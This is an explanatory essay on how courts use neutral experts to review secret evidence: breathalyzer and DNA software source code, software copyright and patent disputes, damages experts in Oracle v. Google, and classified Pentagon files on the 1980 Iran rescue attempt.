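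The review also exposed an adjustment that Draeger had not disclosed, but only because Shaffer revealed it. Both firms had read the code without noticing it. Fuel cells read too low as they age, and when the machine detected this, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between that reading and the infrared one. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as completely independent, but the adjustment made the fuel-cell result depend partly on the infrared one.

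The court accepted the adjustment anyway, partly because of the black-box tests. The machine had measured known samples accurately, and the fuel-cell reading was sometimes higher than the infrared one, which would be unexpected if the program always raised it to match. As a precaution, the court required the State to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year.

Another dispute was about how the machine combined the infrared readings from a single breath. It averaged the first two, averaged the result with the third, and so on, which gave later readings more weight. After four readings, the last counts for half of the result, the third for a quarter, and the first two for an eighth each. The court understood this and approved the method because the end of a breath comes from deep in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood. A defense summary reprinted in Splicetoday's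 *You Broke It!* (2009) wrongly claims that the method gives the first reading more weight than later ones.

Draeger had also switched off a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The court ordered the feature restored but did not throw out earlier results, since the experts mostly agreed that a machine with such an error would freeze rather than print a wrong number.

The defense's expert reported thousands of programming errors. He criticized the outdated style, the heavy use of global variables (values that any part of a program can change) and the lack of a recognizable design standard. Nobody had shown that these problems produced a wrong result, so the court treated them as matters of style or theory and declined to impose a programming standard. That was a fair reading of the evidence, but programmers adopt standards partly to prevent mistakes like the buffer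 overflow, and messy code makes it harder for a reviewer to prove that something is wrong.

The court required detailed public notice of any changes in future versions and told Draeger to offer defense lawyers training on the machine. The parties also asked the court to appoint an independent software firm to review later versions. It declined, but said it would reconsider if someone challenged one.

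States can avoid much of the dispute over access to source code by securing rights to the code when they buy the machine. Minnesota's top court ordered the release of a breath tester's code, which it could do because the state's purchasing terms had given Minnesota the copyright, according to *Minnesota Court Orders Release of Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2007).

### A fault outside the code

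The next New Jersey case was about how police calibrated the Alcotest. Prosecutors charged a state police coordinator, Marc Dennis, with skipping a temperature check and falsely certifying that he had done it. Police had tested 20,667 people on machines he calibrated. One of them, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty solely because of her Alcotest result and wanted to withdraw the plea.

The central question in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *New Jersey v. Cassidy* (2018) was whether the skipped thermometer check mattered. To calibrate an Alcotest, a coordinator heats alcohol solutions to the temperature of human breath. According to the defense's expert, Andreas Stolz, an error of one degree would change the machine's readings by 7%, enough to push a true level of 0.075 over the limit. The State argued that two other temperature probes made the check unnecessary.

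But Draeger made and calibrated both probes. If its laboratory had used the wrong temperature, both would be wrong in the same way and nobody would notice. Thomas Brettell, who designed the procedure when he ran the State's forensic laboratories, testified for the State that he had added the separate thermometer for this reason. The special master, another retired appeals judge, found that Brettell was the only one of the State's four expert witnesses who deserved substantial weight. The special master also found Stolz credible.

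The court adopted the special master's conclusion that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. It vacated the conviction of Cassidy, who had died by then, and let the other affected drivers seek relief. Reviewing the code would not have revealed the problem, because the program could work correctly on a badly calibrated machine.

Cassidy was too poor to hire experts, so the court made the State pay for them. This arrangement became the main issue when New Jersey later replaced the machine.

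### A challenge that nobody would pay for

In January 2023, the State asked the court for a single ruling on the reliability of the replacement machine, the Alcotest 9510, to cover nine pending prosecutions. The court took up only Colleen Cunningham's case. In May, it appointed Judge Richard Geiger as special adjudicator, New Jersey's new term for a special master, and paused many other cases involving the machine.

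Cunningham asked the State to pay for her experts. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025) summarizes her argument that the State wanted a ruling that would apply to everyone and that she was the named defendant only by chance. Geiger agreed in August 2023. The State objected that Cunningham, unlike Cassidy, was not poor, that no police officer was accused of wrongdoing, and that she would have needed experts for her own challenge anyway. It also argued that paying for her experts would create a conflict of interest by giving it a say in whom she hired and how many.

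The court overturned Geiger's order in October. Cunningham applied to the public defender's office, which found her ineligible for help. She asked again in 2024, and in July 2025 the court again refused to make the State pay for her experts, though it ordered the State to pay for daily transcripts. In August it declined to reconsider, and Cunningham eventually withdrew her challenge.

None of the other eight drivers asked to take her place. Someone proposed that the court provide and fund the experts itself, but the court found none of the suggested alternatives viable and thought all of them would cause further delay. On December 19, 2025, it dismissed the case and lifted the hold. After more than two and a half years, nobody had ruled on whether the 9510 was reliable, but prosecutors could use its results. Individual drivers can still challenge the machine at their own expense.

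By then the court had good reason to worry about delay, because drunk-driving cases had been on hold since May 2023. Delay would have been a much weaker objection in the fall of 2023, when the court first overturned Geiger's order. The State's concern about a conflict of interest could have been addressed fairly simply by having Geiger or another official outside the prosecution approve the experts and their budget.

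### Two court-appointed experts who disagreed

Judge Janet Neff, a federal trial judge in Michigan, appointed her own experts in the case of Daniel Gissantaner. Police had found a gun in a locked chest in his house. Gissantaner was a convicted felon who could not legally have a gun, and he faced at least 15 years in prison. The chest belonged to another man who lived in the house, and the case against Gissantaner rested almost entirely on a small amount of DNA from the gun.

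The DNA was a mixture from about three people. The Michigan State Police laboratory analyzed it with STRmix, a program that a New Zealand government institute develops and sells. STRmix attributed 7% of the DNA, equivalent to eight or nine cells, to the smallest contributor, and Gissantaner's profile matched that person. The program calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million:

P(DNA results | Gissantaner and two strangers) / P(DNA results | three strangers)

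This means the results would be 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner's DNA was in the mixture than if it was not. That figure is not the odds that he held the gun, which also depend on the other evidence and on the chance that his cells reached the gun through something he and its owner both touched.

The defense had access to the source code, and its expert, Nathan Adams, reviewed it. He concluded that the developers had departed from basic software engineering practices, so nobody should treat the program as properly validated. The government called STRmix's co-developer, John Buckleton. After two days of hearings, Neff still found the evidence unclear and asked the parties to recommend an expert. She appointed two, Michael Coble and Dan Krane, both well known in forensic DNA analysis. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *United States of America v. Daniel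 Gissantaner* (2019) sets out their reports, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Daniel Gissantaner* (2021) reviews how Neff used them.

| | Coble | Krane | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Adequate: 45 American laboratories had tested and adopted STRmix | The Michigan laboratory's summary set no limits for small, complex samples | The laboratory had tested samples with even less DNA |
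| Peer review | 53 articles; it did not matter that the developers had co-written most of them | Almost none by people without a stake in the program | Anonymous peer review is enough |
| Errors | Probably very rare | Such a high ratio would rarely be a false match, but the laboratory's own error rates were missing | About 1% false matches in a study of 300,000 people, mostly at low ratios |
| Who must accept the method | Forensic DNA specialists, who do | Software engineers and others as well | Wide use in forensic laboratories is enough |
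| This sample | Valid and reliable | Apparently outside the range the laboratory had tested | Admissible |

Krane also cited a 2016 report in which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found such programs reliable for three-person mixtures when the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. That is nearly three times Gissantaner's supposed share.

Neff excluded the evidence in October 2019, partly because of gaps in the laboratory's test data. She also took the disagreement between her two experts as a sign that the result was unreliable.

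The Sixth Circuit reversed her in March 2021. It pointed out that Krane was president of the firm that employed Adams and had previously worked on the case for Gissantaner. The government had told Neff this, and she named the firm as both men's employer in her opinion without remarking on the connection. The appeals court held that Krane could testify for Gissantaner but not as a neutral. That left Coble, whom it called the "only independent expert in the case", and removed the disagreement between the neutral experts.

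The appeals court was right about Krane's role, because he was in effect reviewing a dispute in which his own employee had testified. But his conflict of interest did not make his criticisms wrong, and the opinion of the single remaining expert is a weak basis for calling a question settled. The reversal is more convincing on the test data. The Michigan laboratory had correctly analyzed mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied only 4% of the DNA, and the FBI had tested the program at similarly low levels. Neff had declined the government's offer of more data. The appeals court thought a jury should weigh the remaining doubts after cross-examination.

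Much of the argument between Coble and Krane was about the laboratory's test records rather than the code. Krane wanted the likelihood ratios and false-match rates from the laboratory's tests, which were missing from the tables the government supplied. An expert who can demand such records and has time to study them may be more useful to a judge than one who gives a second opinion on the same incomplete file.

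### Admitting the results without the code

A case involving TrueAllele, a rival DNA program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, reached the Third Circuit in 2026. State police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and the state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on it. TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The trial judge refused Anderson's request for the source code. The experts at the hearing were the parties' own, with Cybergenetics' founder on one side and two defense experts on the other.

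In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, decided in March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the refusal to give the defense the code and the use of the results. The court considered whether the program could be tested and held that testing it did not require the code. The defense had received the underlying algorithm, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it, and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. Cybergenetics had also run the DNA data through programs from five other companies or groups, which gave similar ratios.

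Agreement among six programs is fairly strong evidence that the result did not come from a coding error in one of them. It is weaker evidence against a mistake they share, such as a bad DNA profile from the laboratory or a wrong assumption about how many people contributed to the sample. Also, Cybergenetics itself ran the comparison.

The founder estimated the chance of a false match at about one in 146 trillion. No experiment could confirm such a figure. In a 2014 study of his, the program's false-match rate was 0.005%, or one in 20,000, although false matches became much rarer as the ratio rose.

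Anderson's experts argued that software averages six errors per thousand lines of code, so TrueAllele probably had some. The Third Circuit called this speculation. One of the experts had read TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, though with less access than he wanted. He did not identify a specific error, and the defense had not asked the *Ellis* court to let it use what he had learned. Anderson had pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal, so no jury weighed the evidence.

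### What reading the code added

Black-box tests would probably not have found the Alcotest's buffer overflow. A working machine that measures the same solution twice gets nearly the same result, so it does not request a third sample and the faulty code never runs. A tester could have triggered the fault by supplying samples that disagreed, but would first have had to suspect a problem with third samples. A reviewer who reads the code can see which unusual situations the program treats differently, then test those from the outside.

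Anderson's experts could have gotten some of the same guidance from TrueAllele's change log, because past bugs suggest where to look for new ones, but the log could not include mistakes the company had never noticed.

Code review also has a mixed record. Two firms read the Alcotest's code and missed the fuel-cell adjustment. Adams criticized how the developers had built STRmix, but by the time of the appeal the defense had not used its access to undermine the program's reliability. Of the three programs that defense experts examined in these cases, only the Alcotest's turned out to have an error that could change a result. Three programs are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, especially since access in *Ellis* was limited. The cases do suggest that a court should not assume that secret code is faulty, or that years of successful tests have found every fault.

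Shaffer, the programmer, explained the overflow and disclosed the adjustment that both firms had missed. A neutral who had only the code might have missed the adjustment too.

### Why a neutral still needed an opponent

New Jersey's special masters were judges who decided between the parties' experts. King did not have to weigh any evidence about the code until the defendants won access to it and hired a firm. Geiger had the authority to hold hearings and make findings about the 9510, but nobody was there to argue against the machine.

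Court-appointed experts can do more of the work themselves, but Coble and Krane also benefited from the parties' efforts. They began with the transcripts and exhibits from two days of hearings in which each side's experts had already attacked the other's. The prosecution also told Neff about Krane's ties to the defense. If the conflict of interest had involved ties to the prosecution instead, a defendant who could not afford an investigation might never have discovered it.

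An opposing party can help uncover errors even if some of its complaints are wrong. The court in *Chun* rejected many of the defense expert's complaints, but the defendants' demand for the code is the reason anyone looked for the overflow. Draeger's expert found it while a rival firm was reading the same program, which probably gave Draeger another reason to disclose it.

But a driver like Cunningham has little reason to pay for this. At the time of *Chun*, a first offender just over the limit faced a three-month license suspension, and a full scientific challenge could easily cost more than avoiding that was worth to any one driver. The benefit would go mostly to other drivers. If experts had cost $100,000 in Cassidy's case, the cost would have been less than $5 for each of the 20,667 people whose tests were in doubt.

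## Cases on proprietary code and data in civil disputes

Companies that sue each other over software or patents can usually afford their own experts, unlike drunk-driving defendants. They can also often see the important evidence under a protective order, so both sides can check a court-appointed neutral's work, and in several of these cases they found problems with it.

### Explaining two programs to a judge

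In January 1984 a programmer named Claude Arney left Computer Associates for a competitor, Altai, and took source code with him in breach of his employment agreements. The code was for ADAPTER, a component that let one program run on three IBM operating systems. Arney used it to write a similar component for Altai called OSCAR, and about 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew this until Computer Associates sued in August 1988. Altai then locked up the ADAPTER code, kept Arney away from the project and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR.

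Altai admitted that the first version of its program infringed Computer Associates' copyright, and the court awarded $364,444 for the infringement. The companies still disagreed about whether the rewritten version was too similar to Computer Associates' program, ADAPTER. George Pratt, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, had to decide this without a jury. He explains in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (Pratt, 1991) that he expected a great deal of technical evidence from both sides, so he appointed Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Rule 706, with both companies' consent. Davis wrote a report on the programs and on the party experts' evidence, and both companies cross-examined him at length.

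Davis began with the leading legal test, from *Whelan v. Jaslow*, a 1986 case about software for dental laboratories. The Third Circuit had treated the program's overall purpose, helping to run a dental laboratory, as its single idea. Copyright does not protect ideas, but the court held that it protected nearly everything else about the program, including its "structure, sequence, and organization".

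Davis found two technical mistakes in the *Whelan* test. A program consists of subprograms, which consist of smaller ones, and each has at least one idea of its own. A program is also both a text that programmers write and the behavior that a computer produces when it runs the text. The text and the behavior can have quite different structures. A programmer might write the routine that prints a bill above the routine that adds it up, although the computer does the adding first. A court that compares the "structure" of two programs therefore has to decide which one it means. Pratt rejected the *Whelan* test and compared the programs as text.

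Davis's account of subprograms also helped Computer Associates. The company had registered a copyright in the larger program that contained ADAPTER but never in ADAPTER itself, so Altai argued that Computer Associates could not sue. Pratt accepted Davis's point that protecting a program without its parts would make no sense, and let the suit go ahead.

Davis then rated how much each kind of similarity should matter. A parameter list is the information that passes in and out of a subroutine, and a macro is a single instruction that sets off a series of operations.

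| Element | Davis's rating | Pratt's finding on the rewritten OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | No similarity, because Altai had rewritten it |
| Parameter lists | 100 | Computer Associates had not proved copying |
| Macros | 100 | Computer Associates had not proved copying |
| List of services | 1 | Some overlap, mostly because both programs did the same job |
| Organization chart | Nil | Too simple and obvious to matter |

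On these ratings, code accounts for 83% of the total, so Altai would have scored only 17% if it had copied everything else. Pratt does not say how Davis arrived at the numbers, and another specialist might have rated the parameter lists higher. The companies' experts could check Davis's explanation of text and behavior against what any programmer knows, but his ratings were closer to a judgment about who should win. The ratings probably did not change the result, since Pratt found no proven copying in any category that mattered.

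Davis also admitted that he could not tell whether Altai had copied the parameter lists and macros to any significant extent. He asked the party experts for more evidence but did not get enough. Computer Associates had the burden of proof, so his uncertainty counted against it. The company was partly to blame, because its expert had spent most of his testimony on the first version of OSCAR, which Altai already admitted was copied. The same rule would be much harsher on a party that could not see the code. That party could lose because the neutral expert could not tell what had happened, even if the code's owner had withheld the files that would have settled the question.

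Computer Associates argued on appeal that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis's personal opinions about the facts and the law. In older copyright cases about songs and plays, ordinary listeners or readers decided whether the copying was improper, and experts could not advise them on that point. Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, wrote for the Second Circuit that lay people, including judges, cannot read programs the same way, so trial judges may decide how much expert help they need. He concluded that Pratt had still made the decision himself.

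Pratt's opinion offers some support for that conclusion. It goes further than Davis by suggesting that copyright might not protect a program's behavior at all. But the Second Circuit was in a weak position to judge whether Davis was right. It could overturn Pratt's factual findings only if they were clearly erroneous, and it took its own definition of a parameter list from Davis's report.

Davis's technical help could not protect Pratt from a legal mistake on the trade secret claim, which he dismissed because he thought copyright law displaced it. The Second Circuit eventually reopened the claim after Computer Associates persuaded the judges that Pratt had overlooked its argument that Altai acquired the secrets wrongfully through Arney.

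Most appeals courts that have considered the question now let experts help compare programs. The Ninth Circuit does not, according to *The Use of Technical Experts in Software Copyright Cases* (Balganesh and Menell, 2021). In *Antonick v. Electronic Arts*, a dispute over a football video game, it held that jurors had to compare code written for two different processors without expert testimony. The judge who wrote the decision had called the rule "nutty" at the hearing. Menell was a lawyer in the appeal, so he is not a neutral observer, but the criticism seems fair. The rule would prevent even a court-appointed expert from helping jurors with the final comparison, and much of the American software industry is in the Ninth Circuit's territory.

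### An engineer before a jury

Pratt could question Davis himself and write out his reasons. Jurors in most trials do neither, so it is harder to trace how a neutral influences them. In one patent case, a neutral's opinions can be compared with the jury's verdict in unusual detail.

Monolithic Power Systems sued O2 Micro for a ruling that it had not infringed O2 Micro's patent and that the patent was invalid, and O2 Micro countersued for infringement. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) describes how the trial judge ordered the companies to agree on a neutral expert. After several failed attempts, they chose Professor Santi to testify about the electrical engineering, and he had 35 days to review the material and write a report. The judge told the jurors that the parties had jointly retained Santi at the court's direction, and that they should not give his opinion more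 weight because of this.

The jury considered six of the patent's claims. Filewrapper's *Use of court-appointed expert not abuse of discretion* (2009) reports that Santi thought Monolithic had infringed only claim 12 and that the other five claims were obvious, which would make them invalid. The jury found that Monolithic had infringed claims 12 and 14 and that all six claims were obvious. If infringement and obviousness count as separate questions for each claim, the jury agreed with Santi on ten of twelve.

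One of the two disagreements hurt O2 Micro. Santi evidently did not consider claim 12 obvious, so O2 Micro would have won that argument if the jurors had followed him. It might have lost anyway, because the jurors also found the claims invalid due to an early sale of the invention. O2 Micro argued on appeal that the appointment had burdened its right to a jury trial, but the jurors did not follow Santi's opinion on the point where it would have helped O2 Micro most.

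The Federal Circuit upheld the appointment in 2009 because the judge had followed the steps in Rule 706 and left both companies free to call their own experts. But the Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* quotes the court as troubled by appointing independent experts and by telling jurors that they are neutral. Anderson's *Case Upheld, Though Judge Called Own Expert Witness* (2009) reports that O2 Micro's lawyer called the decision "a direct incursion on the right to trial by jury".

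The companies were soon in court again over similar technology, and the judge again wanted a neutral expert for the jury. *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2Micro International Limited* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) records that O2 Micro objected to Santi because of his role in the first case and his contacts with people acting for Monolithic. Judge Wilken appointed Seth Sanders instead in May 2009 (*Order Concerning Duties and Instructions for Court-Appointed Expert Dr. Seth Sanders*). Santi already knew the technology, but he had also taken positions that one of the companies had reason to dislike.

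### A damages expert with access to the whole record

Oracle owned the Java programming platform and accused Google of copying parts of it for Android, its phone operating system. Oracle's expert first estimated that a license would have been worth between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion. Google argued for zero, or at most about $100 million. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in his *Memorandum Opinion Regarding Rule 706 Expert* that he appointed a neutral economist because of this gap and the complexity of the companies' businesses.

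Alsup first asked the companies to agree on two local candidates. They could not, so he dropped the geographical limit, and they eventually found two. After a hearing with both candidates in August 2011, he chose James Kearl of Brigham Young University.

*Order Setting Assignment for Rule 706 Expert* (Alsup, 2011) gave Kearl access to any part of the record that was not legally privileged, including highly confidential business information once he and his staff had signed an undertaking to follow the protective order. Kearl could attend the depositions of the parties' damages experts. He could communicate with the judge and the companies only through John Cooper, a lawyer who represented him without charge. Using a go-between is a fairly simple way to prevent the private conversations that caused trouble in the cases on technical advisers.

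Alsup made one exception, allowing Kearl to speak informally with each side's experts to clear up ambiguities, and nobody could use those conversations in court. This probably saved time, but neither Oracle nor Google would know what the other's expert had told Kearl. The risk was small because both companies could read his report and most of the underlying documents.

Kearl delivered his report in March 2012, and both companies asked Alsup to exclude parts of it. One dispute was about what Google would have paid in 2006 to license the patents and copyrights in the suit. Kearl suggested that they might be worth as much as the whole portfolio of Java rights for mobile devices. He compared Google to someone who has to pay full price for a hundred-page magazine to read one page. Google might have bought the portfolio to keep its options open, or as insurance against lawsuits.

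Alsup struck those two arguments in his *Order Regarding Daubert Motions Against Dr. James Kearl*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The hypothetical license covered only the rights in the suit, so Google would not have received the rest of Oracle's portfolio. If the portfolio were worth $100 million and Oracle sued over five parts of it in turn, Kearl's method could make Google pay $500 million. Google's lawyers could find this mistake by reading the report because it was in the reasoning, not in hidden data.

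The other dispute was about data that Google controlled. Kearl had taken Google's Android expenses from Google's expert, who had interviewed a Google financial analyst and taken the figures from the company's profit-and-loss statement without auditing it. Excluding those expenses would raise Google's profits from the alleged infringement by about $700 million. Alsup allowed the figures on condition that Google's witnesses could explain them at trial, and he gave Oracle three hours to question each new witness on whom Google's expert relied.

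The neutral had access to the whole record, a staff and his own lawyer, but he still depended on a $700 million figure from one of the parties. Oracle noticed because it had a reason to object and could see where the figure came from.

The jury never heard any of this because Google largely won the first trial in 2012, before the court reached damages. The Federal Circuit later revived Oracle's copyright claim, and both sides prepared new damages estimates for a second trial. In *Memorandum Opinion re Motions in Limine Concerning Rule 706 Expert*, Alsup (2016) again excluded parts of Kearl's analysis because Kearl had relied on another researcher's economic model, and no expert in the case could test the data behind it.

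Under that ruling, a neutral should not present conclusions from data that nobody in the case can check, which is a sensible limit. The ruling leaves open what a judge should do when the neutral can test the data but the opposing party cannot.

Kearl did not testify at the second trial either. The jury decided that Google had made fair use of the Java material, and The Recorder's *How Oracle Went from Nine Zeros to One Zero* (2016) reported that the verdict ended the case before the damages phase.

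The companies had split Kearl's monthly bills. After the first trial, Oracle put Google's share of his fees at $986,978, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Regarding Bill of Costs*, made Oracle repay it as the losing party. Oracle had also had to reimburse Google for the extra work Kearl did because of the third report by Oracle's expert. *Google seeks $3.9 million in costs from Oracle after copyright trial win* (O'Connor, 2016) reports that Google asked for $3.93 million in total costs after the second trial. Android Authority listed $1.8 million of this for the court-appointed expert, though it misprinted the millions as billions. That amount may include the earlier fees.

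Such fees are small beside a claim for billions of dollars. If Kearl's evidence had corrected a $1.4 billion award by 1%, the difference would have been $14 million. But the jury never needed the help that the companies had paid him to give. Alsup still considered the appointment worthwhile, because Oracle's damages expert had needed three attempts to produce a usable study. Kearl's presence may have made both sides' experts more careful, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

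### When a party objects to the neutral

Between the two trials, Oracle tried to have Kearl removed. After accepting Alsup's appointment, he had worked as a party expert for Samsung, which makes Android phones, in its patent suit with Apple. Google had agreed to cover part of Samsung's defense in that suit. Oracle argued that Kearl had in effect joined Google's side of a commercial war.

In *Order Denying Oracle's Motion to Disqualify Rule 706 Expert*, Alsup (2015) concluded that Kearl could still be neutral after testifying in the Apple case. The judge had read all of Kearl's trial testimony. Kearl had valued only Samsung's own patents, which Samsung accused Apple of infringing. Google had not paid for that part of the case, and Kearl had said nothing about Android or Google except to mention briefly that Alsup had appointed him. The judge noted that neither Rule 706 nor the Ninth Circuit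 explains how to assess a court-appointed expert's independence.

Oracle wanted to question Kearl about bias, but said that jurors who learned the court had appointed a possibly biased expert might think the judge favored Google. Alsup said he would warn the jury if the problem came up. A warning is better than nothing, but Oracle's worry was reasonable, because a party that attacks a neutral's independence in front of a jury is also attacking the judge's choice.

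Oracle wanted Alsup to remove Kearl if his other work gave even an appearance of impropriety. The only decision Alsup could find that mentioned such a standard came from the silicone breast implant litigation. A court-appointed expert in that litigation had organized a conference that one of the defendants partly sponsored, taken part in a professional meeting that a defendant organized, and discussed becoming a clinical investigator for a defendant. In 1999 Judge Sam Pointer ruled that none of this had impaired the expert's objectivity or created an appearance of bias to someone who knew all the facts.

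Pointer's ruling is generous to the expert. Talking to a defendant about future work seems at least as serious as Kearl's connection to Google, and many people would think it looks biased. Pointer and Alsup may both have had a practical reason to resist removal, since replacing an expert who has already done the work is slow and expensive. If a court asked about planned outside work before the appointment and required the expert to clear any new work with the judge, it would be less likely to have to choose between delaying the case and keeping an expert whose neutrality is in doubt.

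In 2012, Judge Richard Posner was trying a patent case between Apple and Motorola. After the companies failed to propose a neutral damages expert, he nominated J. Gregory Sidak, the chairman of an economic consulting firm. Apple objected within three days because Sidak had publicly taken positions on licensing that conflicted with its argument and had written articles with one of Motorola's experts. Posner said he was confident that Sidak would be unbiased, but decided to find someone else.

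Posner then ordered the parties' experts to nominate two people, or come to court with the lead lawyers and explain under questioning why they could not. The order led to a neutral expert, but by then time was short. The neutral expert had not filed a report when Posner excluded the damages testimony of both companies' experts and dismissed the case.

Sidak thinks Apple, perhaps together with Motorola, prevented Posner from getting the advice he wanted. Sidak's account calls for some caution because Apple had rejected him as the neutral, and he was an awkward choice because he had co-authored work with Motorola's expert. He is more persuasive about timing, arguing that once each company has paid for a theory of damages, it has little reason to accept a neutral who might reject that theory.

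### What early appointment changed

Posner nominated Sidak again in a patent suit by Brandeis University against several companies, this time early in the case, and nobody objected. In April 2012 he issued written instructions that dealt with most of the problems in the other cases:

- Sidak could ask the parties directly for materials and do his own research.
- He could meet with the parties' experts, with their lawyers present if the parties wished.
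- Apart from administrative matters, he could speak to Posner only with the parties' lawyers present.
- Posner would preside over Sidak's deposition, so that the lawyers could not bully him.
- At trial, Sidak would explain his opinion to the jury in simple language before the lawyers cross-examined him.

Posner at first ruled out any challenge to the reliability of Sidak's evidence, but allowed one about two weeks later. His first ruling would have given Sidak a privilege that no party's expert has, and Kearl's report illustrates why a neutral expert should not have it.

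A team of economists worked full-time for about a month to help Sidak check the three party experts' reports. He also ran a statistical analysis that none of those experts had attempted, to test some of the plaintiff's arguments about what made the patents valuable. He finished his 120-page report before Posner ruled on which party experts could testify, hoping it might help with that decision. Posner's ruling did not mention the report, and Sidak does not know whether Posner used it.

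Sidak nevertheless concludes that the benefits of neutral economists would surely exceed their costs. He predicts that a neutral would rarely cost more than 10% of what the parties spend on outside law firms, and that more cases would settle or end before trial. These predictions are plausible for large disputes over money, since a neutral can often narrow a gap like the one between Apple's and Motorola's experts, whose estimates differed by a factor of 140. But Sidak sells this kind of work, and apart from Posner's patent cases and a review of a credit card settlement, he found only five publicly reported cases with a neutral economist. He does not compare them with similar cases that had no neutral.

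Posner also instructed Sidak to keep everything he received confidential and to destroy it when the case ended. That was a reasonable way to protect the companies' secrets, because the parties kept their own copies and could check his report against them. If only the neutral and the owner had seen the evidence, the same instruction would leave the owner with the only copy, and anyone who later suspected a mistake would need the owner's permission to examine it.

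## Cases on classified evidence

When evidence is classified, the government is usually the party keeping it secret, and its opponent may see none of it. As a result, nobody can check a neutral's work as closely as Oracle and Google checked the work of the neutral damages expert in their case. Most neutrals with access to classified files have sorted documents or argued points of law, and very few have had to judge whether a technical claim was true.

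### Two thousand documents on a failed rescue

In April 1980 American forces tried and failed to rescue the hostages in the US embassy in Tehran. The following year the Washington Post requested records of the mission for its reporter Scott Armstrong under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people sue a federal agency that withholds records but exempts properly classified information. The Department of Defense withheld all or part of about 2,000 documents from the mission's working files, more than 14,000 pages. In 1985 it defended this decision with twelve volumes of supporting material. The Post dropped out because of the expense of answering them, and Armstrong continued without it.

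The trial judge, Louis Oberdorfer, had no good way to review the files. Armstrong could not read them, so he could not point out where the government was wrong. Oberdorfer's law clerks had recently spent months on a similar but less sensitive case, and they would have needed clearances before starting this one. The Pentagon offered a random sample, such as every fiftieth or hundredth page, but Oberdorfer did not think sampling suited the case.

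In January 1988 Oberdorfer appointed Kenneth Bass as special master. Bass, a Washington lawyer, had held a top-secret clearance as the Justice Department's counsel for intelligence policy. Oberdorfer told him to choose a representative sample of the documents and summarize the arguments each side had made, or could make, about withholding them. Bass therefore had to think of arguments for Armstrong about passages Armstrong had never seen. He was not allowed to recommend a result.

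The Pentagon did not question Bass's qualifications or integrity, but it asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the appointment through a writ of mandamus, an order that appeals courts reserve for clear abuses of a trial judge's power. Two of the three appeals judges refused, and Wald (1988) explained why in *In Re United States Department of Defense*. Rule 53 at the time required an "exceptional condition" for such an appointment, and Wald found one in the combination of a huge classified file, no opponent who could read it and no impartial expert witness. Oberdorfer had also kept the decision for himself, unlike the judge in *La Buy*, who had sent two whole trials to a master.

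The Pentagon argued against appointing an outsider because the files were so sensitive. Wald replied that using one lawyer who already had a clearance kept the number of readers small, while using the law clerks would have increased it. She limited the ruling to cases in which the judge and clerks cannot read all the classified documents, the judge has reasonably found serious problems with other methods, and the judge still decides the outcome.

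Judge Kenneth Starr dissented. Rule 53 allowed a master only when an exceptional condition *required* one, and he thought none could be required until cheaper methods had been tried. Oberdorfer had not explained why random sampling would fail, and Starr suspected that Oberdorfer had not read the classified index the Pentagon had already prepared. The majority found no support for that suspicion in the record. At the hearing, Armstrong's lawyer had more or less said that the judge did not trust the government to choose the sample. Starr wrote that if this was true, the judge should say so openly, because it was a serious accusation. He also could not see what distinguished this case from any other large national security case.

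Starr was right that Oberdorfer's explanation was thin. Wald gave a better one when she said that a random sample can miss unusual documents. Bass chose, for example, the transcript of a general's background press briefing, which the government apparently regarded as an accidental release of secrets. If it was the only document of its kind among the 2,000, a random sample of 28, the number Bass eventually picked, would have had a 1.4% chance of including it.

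### What Bass found and what the judge did with it

Bass reviewed all the working files, discussed the main legal issues with both sides, and reported in December 1989, almost two years after his appointment. In the report, he explained how he had chosen the 28 documents, described each one, and summarized the arguments in 19 pages. He sorted the disputes into five categories so that the judge's rulings on a few documents could guide the government's treatment of the rest. In *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense*, Oberdorfer (1991) ruled on only four of the categories because the Pentagon had already conceded the fifth.

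| Bass's category | The dispute | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassified documents | Officials had classified some papers only after the Post's request | The judge accepted the process after a general swore that he had reviewed each one himself |
| Changed circumstances | The government had since released the information elsewhere | The Pentagon had to justify withholding parts of two documents again |
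| Unofficial releases | Former officials had published the information in books | The Pentagon had to explain why it still withheld code names and an intelligence report |
| Open secrets | A knowledgeable reader could work out the information from official releases | The Pentagon had to explain why it withheld the names of several agencies |
| Inadvertent release | A general had briefed reporters on the mission | The Pentagon released the transcript |

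Bass noticed from the markings that officials had classified many of the papers in 1982 or later, after the Post had asked for them. For papers classified after a request, the rules required a senior official to review each one personally, and the general's original statement did not say that he had. In another document, the government had withheld the name of an intelligence source that a reader could discover by comparing the document's date with a published book. Someone without Bass's experience of classification might well have missed both problems, and Armstrong could not have found the first.

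After Bass's report, Armstrong submitted four volumes of public material that he expected to match the secret files. The Pentagon argued that this material should not count unless he could prove that the government had officially released information identical to what was withheld. Oberdorfer rejected this argument because only the Pentagon could compare the two. Once Armstrong had pointed to specific public information, the Pentagon had to make the comparison and explain why release would still do harm.

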